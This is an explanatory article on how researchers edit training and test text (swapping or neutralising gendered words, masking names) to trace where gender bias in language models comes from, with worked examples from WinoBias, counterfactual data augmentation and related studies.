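# Editing text to find where gender bias in language models comes from: gendered words and names

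## Background: how gender appears in text and in a model's behaviour

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely in a given context and uses those estimates to write text or answer questions about it. It shows gender bias when it systematically links jobs, traits or roles with one gender although nothing in the text supports the link. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019), a review, gives an early example from machine translation. When "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." was translated into Hungarian, which has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", and then back into English, the result was "She is a nurse. He is a doctor."

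Gender bias in language models is well established, but its causes are less clear. One way to look for them is to edit the text a model learns from or is tested on. Researchers replace words such as "she" and "father", or hide people's names, and then measure whether the model's bias changes.

### How a model learns from words that appear together

Most language models first learn to predict missing tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes two versions of this task. In next-token prediction, the model estimates the next token from the ones before it. In masked-token prediction, it estimates a hidden token from the ones around it. After each guess, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable.

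A language model can learn gender bias even if no sentence in its training text states a stereotype. If "she" follows "The nurse said that" more often than "he" does in that text, a model that predicts the text well must give "she" the higher probability.

The statistic at work here is co-occurrence, or how often two words appear near each other. Raw counts can mislead, because some words are common everywhere. In the Pile, a large public collection of training text, 66% of words appear at least once near "he" and only 44% near "she", according to *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024). Researchers therefore often compare a count with what chance would produce, using pointwise mutual information:

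PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear in the same short window of text, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word alone. Suppose "nurse" appears in 1,000 windows out of a million and "she" in 100,000. If the two words were independent, they would appear together in about 100 windows. If they actually appear together in 300, the ratio of actual to expected is 3 and the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. Suppose also that "he" appears in 200,000 windows and appears with "nurse" in 100, where chance would give 200. Its PMI with "nurse" is log 0.5, or about −0.7. An explicit gendered co-occurrence occurs when a gendered word appears near another word more often than its counterpart does, as "she" does near "nurse" in this invented text.

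Older models worked from tables of such counts and newer ones learn by prediction, but both draw on the same co-occurrence statistics (*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, 2025). In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how closely these statistics relate to a model's handling of plain facts. They used OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data, and counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its largest city, appeared together in that data. The counts correlated at 0.82 with how well a simple linear formula could reproduce and redirect the model's step from one half to the other. They left stereotypes out of the study, noting that although models associate "pilot" with men, "pilot" does not lead to the word "man" in the way "France"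 leads to "Paris". The result makes a similar mechanism for gender plausible but does not show that one exists.

### Gendered words, names and other cues

In the sentence "Mary said she was late for her shift as a nurse", several words could lead a reader to picture a woman. "She" and "her" are gendered words, which mark gender by their meaning or form, as "father" and "Mrs." do. "Mary" is a stereotyped name, which readers and models associate with one gender and with the traits or jobs that stereotypes assign to that gender. "Nurse" can mean a man or a woman and only suggests a gender, but many readers would still picture a woman if the sentence were "Someone said they were late for their shift as a nurse".

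Sociolinguists use different categories, which *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) brought into the study of bias in language software. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must agree with. In Spanish, for example, "the new nurse" is "el enfermero nuevo" or "la enfermera nueva". English, on most accounts, has no grammatical gender, and neither "the" nor "new" changes with the nurse's gender. Referential gender exists only where an expression refers to a particular person and marks that person's gender, as "she" does in the sentence about Mary, or "policeman" when the speaker means a certain man.

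Lexical gender is a property of the word itself and doesn't depend on whether the word refers to a real person. "Mother" and "Mrs." have lexical gender. So does "son" in "Every son loves his parents", which takes the pronoun "his" even though it refers to no particular son. Social gender covers the roles and expectations that a society attaches to gender. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" infer that the cousin is a woman, although neither "cousin" nor "librarian" has a female meaning.

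Cao and Daumé assembled a list of English titles and nouns with lexical gender and used it to remove cues from test sentences. They judged that no such list could be made for social gender, because its cues can appear anywhere. Some entries in the lexical list are also hard to classify. "Actress" is female by meaning, but "actor" is male by meaning in some varieties of English and male only by expectation in others.

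One test in *Guilt by Association* (2026) uses an indirect social cue for gender. The model reads "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and gives the person's likely gender. The paper compares this answer with the one the model gives for someone who was walking down the street. The cosmetics store sentence contains no gendered word, name or job, and the person doesn't go into the store.

A name like "Mary" signals gender almost as reliably as a pronoun, although no dictionary defines it as female. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, tests names and pronouns separately. One experiment uses the 25 most popular male and female names in US census data. The other uses 25 names that are as gender-neutral as possible and adds "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". The first experiment relies on the assumption that a model has seen the popular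 names often enough in training to associate them with a gender. The model presumably learns this association from the words around each name, many of which are gendered. "Mary", for example, appears near "she", "Mrs." and "sister", whether or not the text mentions an occupation such as nursing.

### WinoBias and the bias gap

Researchers need to measure a bias before they can look for its source. Many do this with WinoBias, a set of 3,160 test sentences that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Coreference resolution means deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. Each WinoBias sentence mentions two people by their occupations and then uses a pronoun for one of them, and a program has to work out which.

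The sentences use 40 occupations, each labelled stereotypically male or female according to which gender held the majority of those jobs in US labour statistics from 2017. Women made up 2% of carpenters, 20% of developers, 90% of nurses and 95% of secretaries. Editors, at 52% women, count as a female occupation just as secretaries do, and salespeople, at 48%, count as a male one, so the labels are weak evidence of a stereotype for occupations near the middle of the list.

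Zhao and colleagues wrote two types of sentence. In Type 1, a reader can work out who the pronoun refers to only by using knowledge of the world. In Type 2, the grammar also helps. For example, in "The driver greeted the nurse and then asked her for directions", "her" cannot refer to the driver.

AI Snake Oil's *Quantifying ChatGPT's gender bias* gives an example of a Type 1 pair. One sentence is "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with many pending cases," and the other replaces "he" with "she". The pronoun refers to the lawyer in both, because the person who hires is the one who needs help. But in the WinoBias statistics, only 35% of lawyers are women, compared with 85% of assistants, so only the sentence with "he" fits the stereotype.

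Now score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and subtract the second score from the first. A model that picks the lawyer for "he" and the assistant for "she" gets 1 − 0 = 1. A model that picks the lawyer both times gets 1 − 1 = 0. So does one that picks the assistant both times, since it is wrong but the stereotype does not explain why. Over a whole set of pairs this becomes the bias gap, which Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, write as

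B = Acc(pro) − Acc(anti)

where Acc(pro) is the share of right answers on sentences that fit the stereotype and Acc(anti) the share on those that go against it. Researchers usually multiply B by 100 and speak of points.

Comparing a model's accuracy on "she" with its accuracy on "he" can hide stereotyping. Sun and colleagues imagine a model that correctly links "secretary" to women 60% of the time and to men 20% of the time, with the figures reversed for "doctor". Its average accuracy is 40% for each gender, which looks fair, but it is 60% accurate when the correct answer fits the stereotype and only 20% accurate when it doesn't.

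The neural system that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2018 scored 76.0 on Type 1 sentences that fit the stereotype and 49.4 on those that went against it, a gap of 26.6. On Type 2 sentences, where grammar offers more help, the gap was 13.5. In AI Snake Oil's test, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, got 8% of the stereotypical questions wrong and 26% of those that went against the stereotype, a gap of 18 points. The 2018 figures are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false links, so they are not strictly comparable with GPT-4's error rates. The test sentences were probably in GPT-4's training data, which makes its errors puzzling and means that a small gap in a later model could come from memorisation.

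Gaps remain in more recent models, at least in fairly small ones. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, whose parameters anyone can download. The gaps ranged from 6.7 points for Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) to 29.2 points for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters).

### Why counting words does not find the source

A model that associates "nurse" with women may have learned this from "she" near "nurse", from women's names such as "Mary" near "nurse", or from something else, such as words about caring that often appear in passages about women. The obvious way to find out is to count how often each pattern occurs in the training text.

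In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined Dolma, the text used to train the first OLMo model. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations leaned female, and "homemaker" leaned furthest, at 84.8% female. The proportions correlated strongly with those in text the model wrote before any further tuning, so the counts carry some information about the model's bias.

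These counts do not show which cue is responsible. Passages that put "she" near "nurse" tend to put women's names there too, as the sentence about Mary does, so the two counts rise together. The counts are also normally made without checking whom a pronoun refers to. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) matched pronouns with professions whenever both occurred in the same document, and they acknowledge that the two may not concern the same person. The sentence "The nurse rang Mr. Hill because he had missed his appointment" adds to the count of "he" near "nurse" whatever the nurse's gender.

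A word can also be associated with a gender indirectly, through other words. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) gives the example of "engineer" and "handsome". Both are stereotypically masculine, so an association between them follows the stereotype even though neither is a gendered word or a name. A method's results depend partly on whether it captures these indirect links. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) compares direct co-occurrence with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that are similar when the words appear in similar contexts. "Nurse" and "housekeeper" scored considerably more female with direct co-occurrence than with embeddings.

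A study of month names suggests that indirect links between words may be durable. In word embeddings, the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, removed every sentence in which two months appeared together and retrained the embeddings, but the circle remained. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season, which together carry the pattern. They did not test gender, but if it works in a similar way, a model could still associate "nurse" with women without ever being trained on a sentence containing both "she" and "nurse".

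Counts of gendered words in training text can also be misleading. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked versions of the newer OLMo 3, saved at successive points in training, to write stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. After a training stage that used about 2.1 million sample instructions and responses, the odds that the model would make the worker a woman were 2.31 times what they had been before. Yet female words outnumbered male ones in that material by only 7.7%, and mentions of the 15 occupations in the study leaned mostly male. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither figure accounts for the shift. The ranking of jobs persisted throughout, with carpenters and mechanics the least likely to be women.

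Nadkarni and colleagues follow the standard view in causal inference that a feature of the training text is a cause of a behaviour if a controlled change to the feature measurably changes the behaviour. It need not be the only cause. In the nurse example, this means altering "she" while keeping "Mary", or hiding "Mary" while keeping "she", and measuring how much the bias gap changes each time.

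## What an edit to a text can measure

### The effect of an edit

Suppose researchers train one model on a collection of text and another on the same collection with every "she" and "he" changed to "they". They then test both on WinoBias. The effect of the edit is the first model's bias gap minus the second's:

Δ = B(original) − B(edited)

If the gaps are 20 and 8 points, the effect is 12 points. A negative effect means that the edit made the bias worse.

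The subtraction is meaningful only if the two models differ in nothing except the edit. They need the same design, settings and starting values, and they must train on the same documents, apart from the edit, in the same order. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides a family of models that makes such comparisons possible. All the models trained on public text in a known order, and each has 154 checkpoints, or saved states from which training can restart. A researcher can go back to a checkpoint, change the pronouns in the text that comes next and resume training with everything else unchanged.

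Chance alone can produce large differences in bias. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained Google's 2018 model BERT 25 times on the same text, varying only the random starting values and the order of the text. They measured bias on Winogender, a test similar to WinoBias, as the correlation between the model's gender associations for 60 occupations and the real share of women in each. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher who compared one model trained on the original text with one trained on the edited text, each with a different random start, could easily find a large difference even if the edit had no effect.

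Sellam and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each of the 25 models with itself before and after further training on text with randomly swapped pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). But the comparison does not quite meet the definition above, because the models trained on the swapped text had 50,000 more training steps than the originals.

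Training may not be exactly repeatable in practice. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same stretch of training from the same checkpoint, with the same text in the same order, and got different results. They attribute the differences to small irregularities that arise when many processors share the work. They therefore ran each condition several times and reported the average and the spread.

### Training text and test text

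Researchers edit training text to find out which data a model learned its bias from, and test text to find out which cues a finished model responds to. Editing test text takes much less compute because it requires no training, but the two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

In WinoBias, for example, changing the pronouns in the lawyer and assistant pair to "they" makes the two sentences identical, so the model gives the same answer to both and the bias gap is zero. Masking names changes nothing, because the sentences contain no names. Judged by these edits to the test text, the entire gap comes from pronouns. But only an edit to the training text could show whether the model learned to associate lawyers with men partly from sentences like "John is a lawyer in Leeds", which contain a man's name but no gendered word.

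Editing a test text can also mislead by producing text unlike anything the model has seen. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this problem with images by replacing a random 90% of each picture with a uniform colour. A model trained on ordinary pictures classified 76.68% of them correctly, but only 0.5% of the degraded ones. A new model trained on the degraded pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the first model's failure was due to the unfamiliarity of the pictures rather than the missing information. Similarly, a language model that has rarely seen a sentence like "E1 said they were late" could change its answer for reasons unrelated to gender.

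The problem is worse when two cues nearly always occur together, as a woman's name and "she" do. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) show that changing only one such cue creates combinations that the training data lacked, such as a medical model having to make predictions about pregnant men. In simulations where they knew how much each input mattered, neural networks and random forests made two strongly correlated inputs look more important than other inputs with the same weight. They recommend alternatives such as removing an input and retraining the model.

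Retraining has the opposite weakness. If two cues carry the same information, a model trained without one can learn the same association from the other, and its behaviour may hardly change until both are removed. For example, if researchers neutralise "she" near "nurse" in the training text and the bias gap stays the same, the original model may still have learned the association from "she", and the retrained model from women's names.

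Changing the gender in a text also changes its wording, and models can be sensitive to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed 14.1%. They call every gender edit a "compound treatment" because it combines a change of gender with an incidental change of words, and they recommend comparing it with a paraphrase that changes about as many words.

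Some gender effects remain after this comparison. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the gendered words in a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. The shift rarely changed the model's final answer, so a count of changed answers would have made it look negligible. The same kind of control would be useful in training text, where researchers could compare a pronoun edit with an equally large edit unrelated to gender.

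### How to edit part of a model's training

Training a large model from the beginning for every edit is very expensive. Nadkarni and colleagues set out a cheaper procedure in three stages, in which researchers repeat only a short stretch of training. It uses the following notation:

- M₁, …, M_T are the model's checkpoints in order.
- D_t is the batch of documents that the model reads between checkpoints M_{t−1} and M_t.
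- 𝓔 is a set of test items, each with an input x and a correct answer y.
- F is the score of a checkpoint on an item, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Researchers choose test items on which the model shows the behaviour they want to explain. For their gender experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues chose WinoBias pairs on which the model was right when the sentence fitted the stereotype and wrong when it did not. This selection guarantees a bias gap of 100 points on these pairs. Because repeated training runs differ, some of that gap could disappear in a second run even without any edit to the text. The fair comparison is therefore with a model retrained on the unedited batch, and Nadkarni and colleagues trained such models too.

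A matching function g(d, (x, y)) equals 1 if document d seems relevant to the item (x, y) and 0 if it does not. A document qualifies for editing if it matches at least one chosen item. In the gender experiment, a document matched if it mentioned one of the chosen occupations. This kind of matching is crude. When Nadkarni and colleagues used similar methods to find documents about facts, they had GPT-5 check a sample. Only 9.8% to 61.3% of the matched documents, depending on the method and the set of questions, contained enough information to answer the question.

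Researchers edit the matching documents and leave the others alone, which gives a new batch, D_t^int. They then return to M_{t−1} and train it on the new batch with the same settings and document order as before. This produces a new checkpoint, M_t^int, and they compare its score on the chosen items with M_t's score.

Nadkarni and colleagues changed pronouns in 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents in a batch, which amounted to less than 1% of the tokens. Such a small edit isolates the pronouns well but could be too weak to have an effect. In this case it was enough to reduce the bias. Replacing whole documents is more powerful, but it also changes the topics and vocabulary of the training text.

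A feature can have an effect without being the only cause, as Nadkarni and colleagues found with facts such as the capital of France. They replaced all the documents in a batch that mentioned both "Paris" and "France", and did the same for many other facts. The model then learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 points higher than if it had always guessed the most common answer. The learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half of a fact, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the batch.

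The procedure also measures only what one batch contributes. If a model has already been trained on millions of sentences that put "she" near "nurse", editing the next batch does not undo that earlier learning.

### Editing words and names separately

To compare gendered words with names, researchers need four models. They train one on the original text, one on text with the gendered words neutralised, one on text with the names masked, and one on text with both edits. This is a two-by-two design. The bias gaps below are invented:

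| | Names kept | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered words kept | 20 | 15 |
| Gendered words neutralised | 8 | 6 |

Neutralising the words first lowers the gap by 12 points, from 20 to 8. Neutralising them after the names are masked lowers it by 9 points, from 15 to 6. Masking the names lowers the gap by 5 points if done first, from 20 to 15, and by 2 points if done second, from 8 to 6.

The effect of words thus depends on whether the names are still there. The interaction term measures by how much:

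I = B(original) − B(words) − B(names) + B(both) = 20 − 8 − 15 + 6 = 3

Here B(words) is the gap after neutralising only the words, and B(names) the gap after masking only the names. Either edit alone would remove the 3 points of bias. Adding the effects of each edit when made first, 12 and 5, counts these points twice and gives 17, although the two edits together remove only 14.

One way to avoid double counting is to average over the two orders. Words then account for (12 + 9) / 2 = 10.5 points and names for (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5, which add up to 14. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It splits the 3 shared points equally by convention, not because the experiment found an equal split. A more literal report would attribute 9 points to words alone, 2 to names alone and 3 to either. The 6 points that remain after both edits are residual bias.

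The interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because it combines the errors of four gaps. If each gap had an independent standard error of 1 point, the standard error would be about 1.4 points for a single effect and 2 for the interaction. An interaction of 3 points could then easily be due to chance.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) ran a complete experiment with this design. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to do coreference resolution and tested it on WinoBias, with ten random starts for each condition. They masked names and added gender-swapped copies of the training sentences instead of neutralising gendered words. The gap was 6.63 points with the original text, 7.26 with names masked, 2.30 with swapped copies and 2.42 with both. Adding swapped copies reduced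 the gap by 4.33 points when names were left in and by 4.84 when they were masked. Masking names seemed to increase the gap slightly both with and without swapped copies, but the increase over the original text was not statistically significant.

The experiment measures only what the coreference training text added, so these figures do not show that names are harmless in general. RoBERTa had already been trained on a much larger body of unedited text, and whatever it had learned there about "Mary" or "nurse" was available to all four versions.

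### Why the effects of words and names overlap

A model learns that "Mary" is a woman's name largely from nearby words such as "she", so changing "she" to "they" throughout the training text also removes much of the evidence for this. Masking the names afterwards then removes less bias, 2 points instead of 5 in the invented example.

Tests of trained models fit this account. *MISGENDERED* (2023) reports that models predict feminine pronouns much more accurately after feminine names than after masculine ones, and that the reverse holds for masculine pronouns. The paper suggests that the models memorised these pairings from their training text.

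Models can also infer a name's gender from its spelling. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gave ChatGPT sentences to complete about people with invented names. ChatGPT used a feminine pronoun 71% of the time for names ending in a vowel, such as "Pelcra", and 25% of the time for names ending in a consonant, such as "Pelcrad". Because the names were new, ChatGPT must have generalised from real names with similar endings rather than learned the invented names' genders from nearby pronouns. It presumably did learn the gender of many of those real names from pronouns.

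Names can keep their gender associations even when the gendered words around them are swapped. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a large version of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia text with gender-swapped copies added. They had it fill the blank in sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college" and counted the answers that differed reliably between women's and men's names. The average count per sentence pattern fell only from 3.4 to 3.1. When they replaced the names with gendered nouns such as "the poetess", it fell from 1.0 to 0.1. The associations of names probably remained because women's names appear near certain subjects and activities whatever pronouns surround them.

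Editing names may also affect how a model treats gendered words. In another experiment, Webster and colleagues added copies of the text in which they swapped names starting with A to M for names of random gender. The count for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2. It also fell from 2.5 to 2.0 for names starting with N to Z, which they had not replaced, and from 1.1 to 0.8 for gendered nouns. The last two changes are small, but they suggest that the model connects individual names and words to a more general notion of gender.

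In test text, the two cues can overlap in a different way. In "Mary said she was late for her shift", either the name or the pronouns would be enough to indicate a woman. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model's bias gap on such sentences is 20 points. The gap stays at 20 when researchers neutralise only the pronouns or mask only the names, but drops to 0 when they do both. Each edit has no effect if made first and lowers the gap by 20 points if made second, so the interaction is −20. A researcher who tested each edit only on its own would wrongly conclude that neither cue mattered.

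### Removing a cue or balancing it

Neutralisation removes a gender cue, while a gender swap can balance or reverse it. Imagine 100 training sentences about nurses, of which 90 contain "she" and 10 contain "he". The possible edits leave very different text behind:

| Edit | "she" | "he" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 |
| Neutralise every pronoun | 0 | 0 |
| Add a swapped copy of every sentence (CDA) | 100 | 100 |
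| Swap a random half of the sentences (CDS) | about 50 | about 50 |
| Swap every sentence | 10 | 90 |

Swapping every sentence replaces the association between nurses and women with an equally strong one between nurses and men. The bias gap can therefore change by more than the original pronouns contributed to it. Webster and colleagues met this problem when they continued training models on swapped sentences alone. The bias measures moved further than when they also used the originals, but sometimes went past zero, so the models associated jobs with the opposite gender. Biderman and colleagues and Nadkarni and colleagues also changed pronouns in only one direction. Their experiments can show that pronouns influence bias, but not how much of the original bias came from pronouns.

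Neutralisation avoids this problem, but a model that has never read "she" or "he" may be unable to use them in a test. If it guesses at random on WinoBias, it will be right equally often on both kinds of sentence, and its bias gap will be close to zero. Researchers need to check that its accuracy has not dropped sharply before they credit the edit with removing bias. With a balanced swap, the model still learns to use both pronouns.

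Removing and balancing cues can also change different parts of a model. Orgad and colleagues trained RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies. They measured bias as the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the model's tendency to recognise women in it more often than men. Removing first names and gendered words from the training biographies lowered the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.70, while discarding biographies until each occupation had as many women as men lowered it to 0.32.

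But the balanced model still held more information about gender in its internal numbers than the model trained without the cues. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns those numbers into an answer, on the original biographies, the balanced model's correlation rose again to 0.70. Balancing had mainly changed how the model used gender at the last step. In their coreference experiment, training a model with swapped copies had a deeper effect. After the same kind of retraining, that model's WinoBias gap rose from 2.30 to 3.67 points, still well below the 6.07 points of the model trained only on the original text.

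## Editing gendered words

To remove or balance the gendered words in millions of sentences, researchers need a program that finds each word and chooses a replacement. The simplest programs use a list of word pairs, while others add grammatical rules or have a language model rewrite the sentence. If the program also introduces mistakes or new content, a change in the bias gap may result from those instead of from the edits to gendered words.

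### Swapping words from a list

Counterfactual data augmentation, or CDA, comes from Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. They start with a training text D, whose items each have an input x and a correct answer y, and a function c that swaps the gendered words in an input. The new training text is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

The program keeps every original item and adds a swapped copy with the same answer. If "he" referred to the doctor in the original, "she" refers to the doctor in the copy.

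In the naive version, c replaces each word that appears in a list of pairs, such as "king" and "queen", with its partner. The grammar-aware version also uses part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role, to change "her" to "him" in "I know her" but to "his" in "her coat". It leaves a gendered word alone if the word refers to the same person as a proper noun, so "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth".

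The invented passage below follows the list that Lu and colleagues printed, and assumes that the naive version always changes "her" to "him".

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Anna is a nurse, and she loves her job. The receptionist likes her manager, who trained her. The surgeon, a Bachelor of Medicine, said he taught himself to code. |
| Naive swap | Anna is a nurse, and he loves him job. The receptionist likes him manageress, who trained him. The surgeon, a Spinster of Medicine, said she taught himself to code. |
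| Grammar-aware swap | Anna is a nurse, and she loves her job. The receptionist likes his manageress, who trained him. The surgeon, a Spinster of Medicine, said she taught himself to code. |

The grammar-aware version gets "her" right and keeps Anna's pronouns. The other errors remain because they come from the list, which pairs "manager" with "manageress" and "bachelor" with "spinster" but has no entry for "himself". In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (Tokpo and Calders, 2023), a list-based program made the same kind of error on real text, turning someone's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy".

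The rule about named people also has a drawback. CDA adds an identical copy of the sentence about Anna, so "she" now appears near "nurse" twice. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, warn that this could strengthen a bias instead of weakening it, and they swap first names as well. The outcome depends on how many sentences the rule leaves unchanged. In the earlier example of 100 sentences about nurses, 90 have "she" and 10 have "he". If half of each group are about named people, grammar-aware CDA produces 140 sentences with "she" and 60 with "he". The female share falls from 90% to 70%, whereas the naive version would bring it to 50%.

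Lu and colleagues found a difference in this direction when they trained a small language model. They measured how much the probability of an occupation changed between openings such as "He is a" and "She is a". The naive swap reduced this gap in probability by 85% and the grammar-aware swap by 46%. The test favours the naive swap because they also used it to make the test sentences. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 83.4 to 83.6 with the naive swap, despite its ungrammatical text, and to 84.0 with the grammar-aware one.

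A careful list can avoid most of these errors. Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, swapped the gendered words in two novels using a list of more than 930 entries that spells out every plural and possessive form. Some entries work in only one direction, so "mayoress" becomes "mayor" but "mayor" stays as it is. "Count" becomes "Countess" only when it is capitalized, so "I count the apples" doesn't change. A language model chooses between "him" and "his" or between "her" and "hers", and the program checks that the model's answer is one of the two options.

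With this design, no word outside the list can change, but the program can still miss gendered words. Draelos had to correct or adjust 42 of the 3,407 sentences in *The Great Gatsby* and about 15 of the 7,104 in *Pride and Prejudice*. Draelos reviewed only excerpts of *Pride and Prejudice*, so more errors probably remain there.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2026) also use fixed rules to rewrite an answer about a female patient as one about a male patient, and vice versa. They then check whether a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, rates the two versions differently.

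### What each edit does to the text

CDA can double the length of the training text. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that the resulting text is statistically unnatural, because nearly every word appears an even number of times, no word appears just once, and the vocabulary is small for a text of that length. To avoid this, they proposed counterfactual data substitution (CDS), in which the program either swaps all the listed words in a document or leaves the document alone, with equal probability. Deciding once per document keeps a person's gender consistent across sentences. Tokpo and Calders note that the supposed harm from duplication had not been shown empirically.

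CDS balances the text only on average. If a rare occupation appears in four documents, all with "she", the program has a one in eight chance of swapping all four or none of them, which leaves the occupation tied to a single gender. CDA always produces equal numbers of "he" and "she".

One-way replacement changes words in one direction only, for example every "he" to "she". The table compares it with the other edits.

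| Edit | Length | Frequency of listed words | Gender information left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | Up to double | Equal within each pair | People still have a gender, but it no longer predicts their job |
| CDS | Unchanged | Roughly equal within each pair | As with CDA, apart from chance imbalances |
| One-way replacement | Unchanged | One word of each pair disappears and the other becomes more common | Everyone appears to have the same gender |
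| Neutralisation | Nearly unchanged | Both words disappear and neutral words become more common | None from the listed words |

One-way replacement often changes only pronouns, which can leave contradictions such as "the father said she was tired". A model trained on this text may learn that "she" is a weak sign of gender, along with new links between "she" and particular jobs.

Neutralisation can remove information unrelated to stereotypes. When "She told him that he was late" becomes "They told them that they were late", the verb changes too, and the reader no longer knows who was late. "They" can also be plural, a difficulty that Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) discuss in connection with gender-neutral rewriting in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*. A model trained on neutralised text may therefore do worse at coreference resolution simply because the text contained fewer clues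 about who was who.

### Neutral words in ten training examples

In Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, the edits affect only a handful of examples. They compared three ways to replace gendered words:

- a single word, "person", for every gendered word
- a neutral counterpart, such as "they" for "he" or "schoolkid" for "schoolgirl"
- a phrase that mentions both genders, such as "she and he" for "she" or "either girl or boy" for "boy"

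They hid the gendered words in a set of texts, had BERT predict them, and chose the texts where its confidence in male and female words differed most, which they treated as the most biased. They edited these texts and trained BERT on them for 30 passes, scoring it only on the positions where gendered words had been. Ten texts from Wikipedia contained 191 listed words on average, so the training set was larger than the number of texts suggests.

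The StereoSet test measures how often a model chooses a stereotypical answer over an anti-stereotypical one, with 50% as the ideal. With ten examples and the phrases that mention both genders, BERT's score fell from 60.3% to 59.4%. With 100 examples it fell to 58.0%, but BERT also chose meaningful words over meaningless ones less often, 78.7% of the time instead of 84.2%. Ten examples with neutral counterparts left the stereotype score at 60.3%. On CrowS-Pairs, another test where 50 is ideal, the score fell from 57.3 to 54.6 with the phrases and to 55.5 with the neutral counterparts.

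These changes do not show where BERT's bias came from. Thakur and colleagues selected texts on which BERT was already biased, but that is not evidence that BERT learned the bias from those texts. Repeated training on "she and he" can make such answers more likely without changing much of what BERT learned from its original text. In one example, BERT filled the blank in "[blank] is very caring and kind" with "She" before the training and "He" afterwards.

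The selection of examples can also go wrong. The list treats "Will" and "May" as names, and BERT's confidence differed almost as much between them as between "he" and "she". The version of BERT in the main experiments ignores capital letters, so much of this difference probably reflects the verbs "will" and "may".

### Rewriting sentences with a language model

A word list cannot distinguish between two people who share a pronoun. In the sentence "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her", the last "her" is the friend. A program that changes only the first woman into a man should replace "she" with "he" and the first "her" with "his", but keep the last "her". The rewriting model in Qian and colleagues did this correctly. The rule-based tool AugLy wrote "him friends cheek" and also changed the friend into a man, and TextFlint, another rule-based tool, changed nothing.

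Qian and colleagues built their model by training BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, on 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages that 524 paid workers helped produce. About 70% of the pairs involve gender, and the rest involve race or age. The model takes a passage, a word to change and a target such as "man", "woman" or "non-binary/underspecified", and rewrites every expression that refers to the same person as that word. To edit a training text, the program picks one word and one target at random for each passage and replaces the original with the rewrite. Qian and colleagues call this perturbation augmentation, although, like CDS, it replaces text instead of adding copies.

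The model's output was closer to human rewrites than the other tools' output, scoring 86.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, compared with 80.6 for AugLy and 72.3 for TextFlint. The comparison favours the model because it learned from rewrites collected in the same way. The model also changes names, turning "Queen Victoria" into "King Victor" in one passage, so an experiment that uses it cannot separate the effect of gendered words from that of names.

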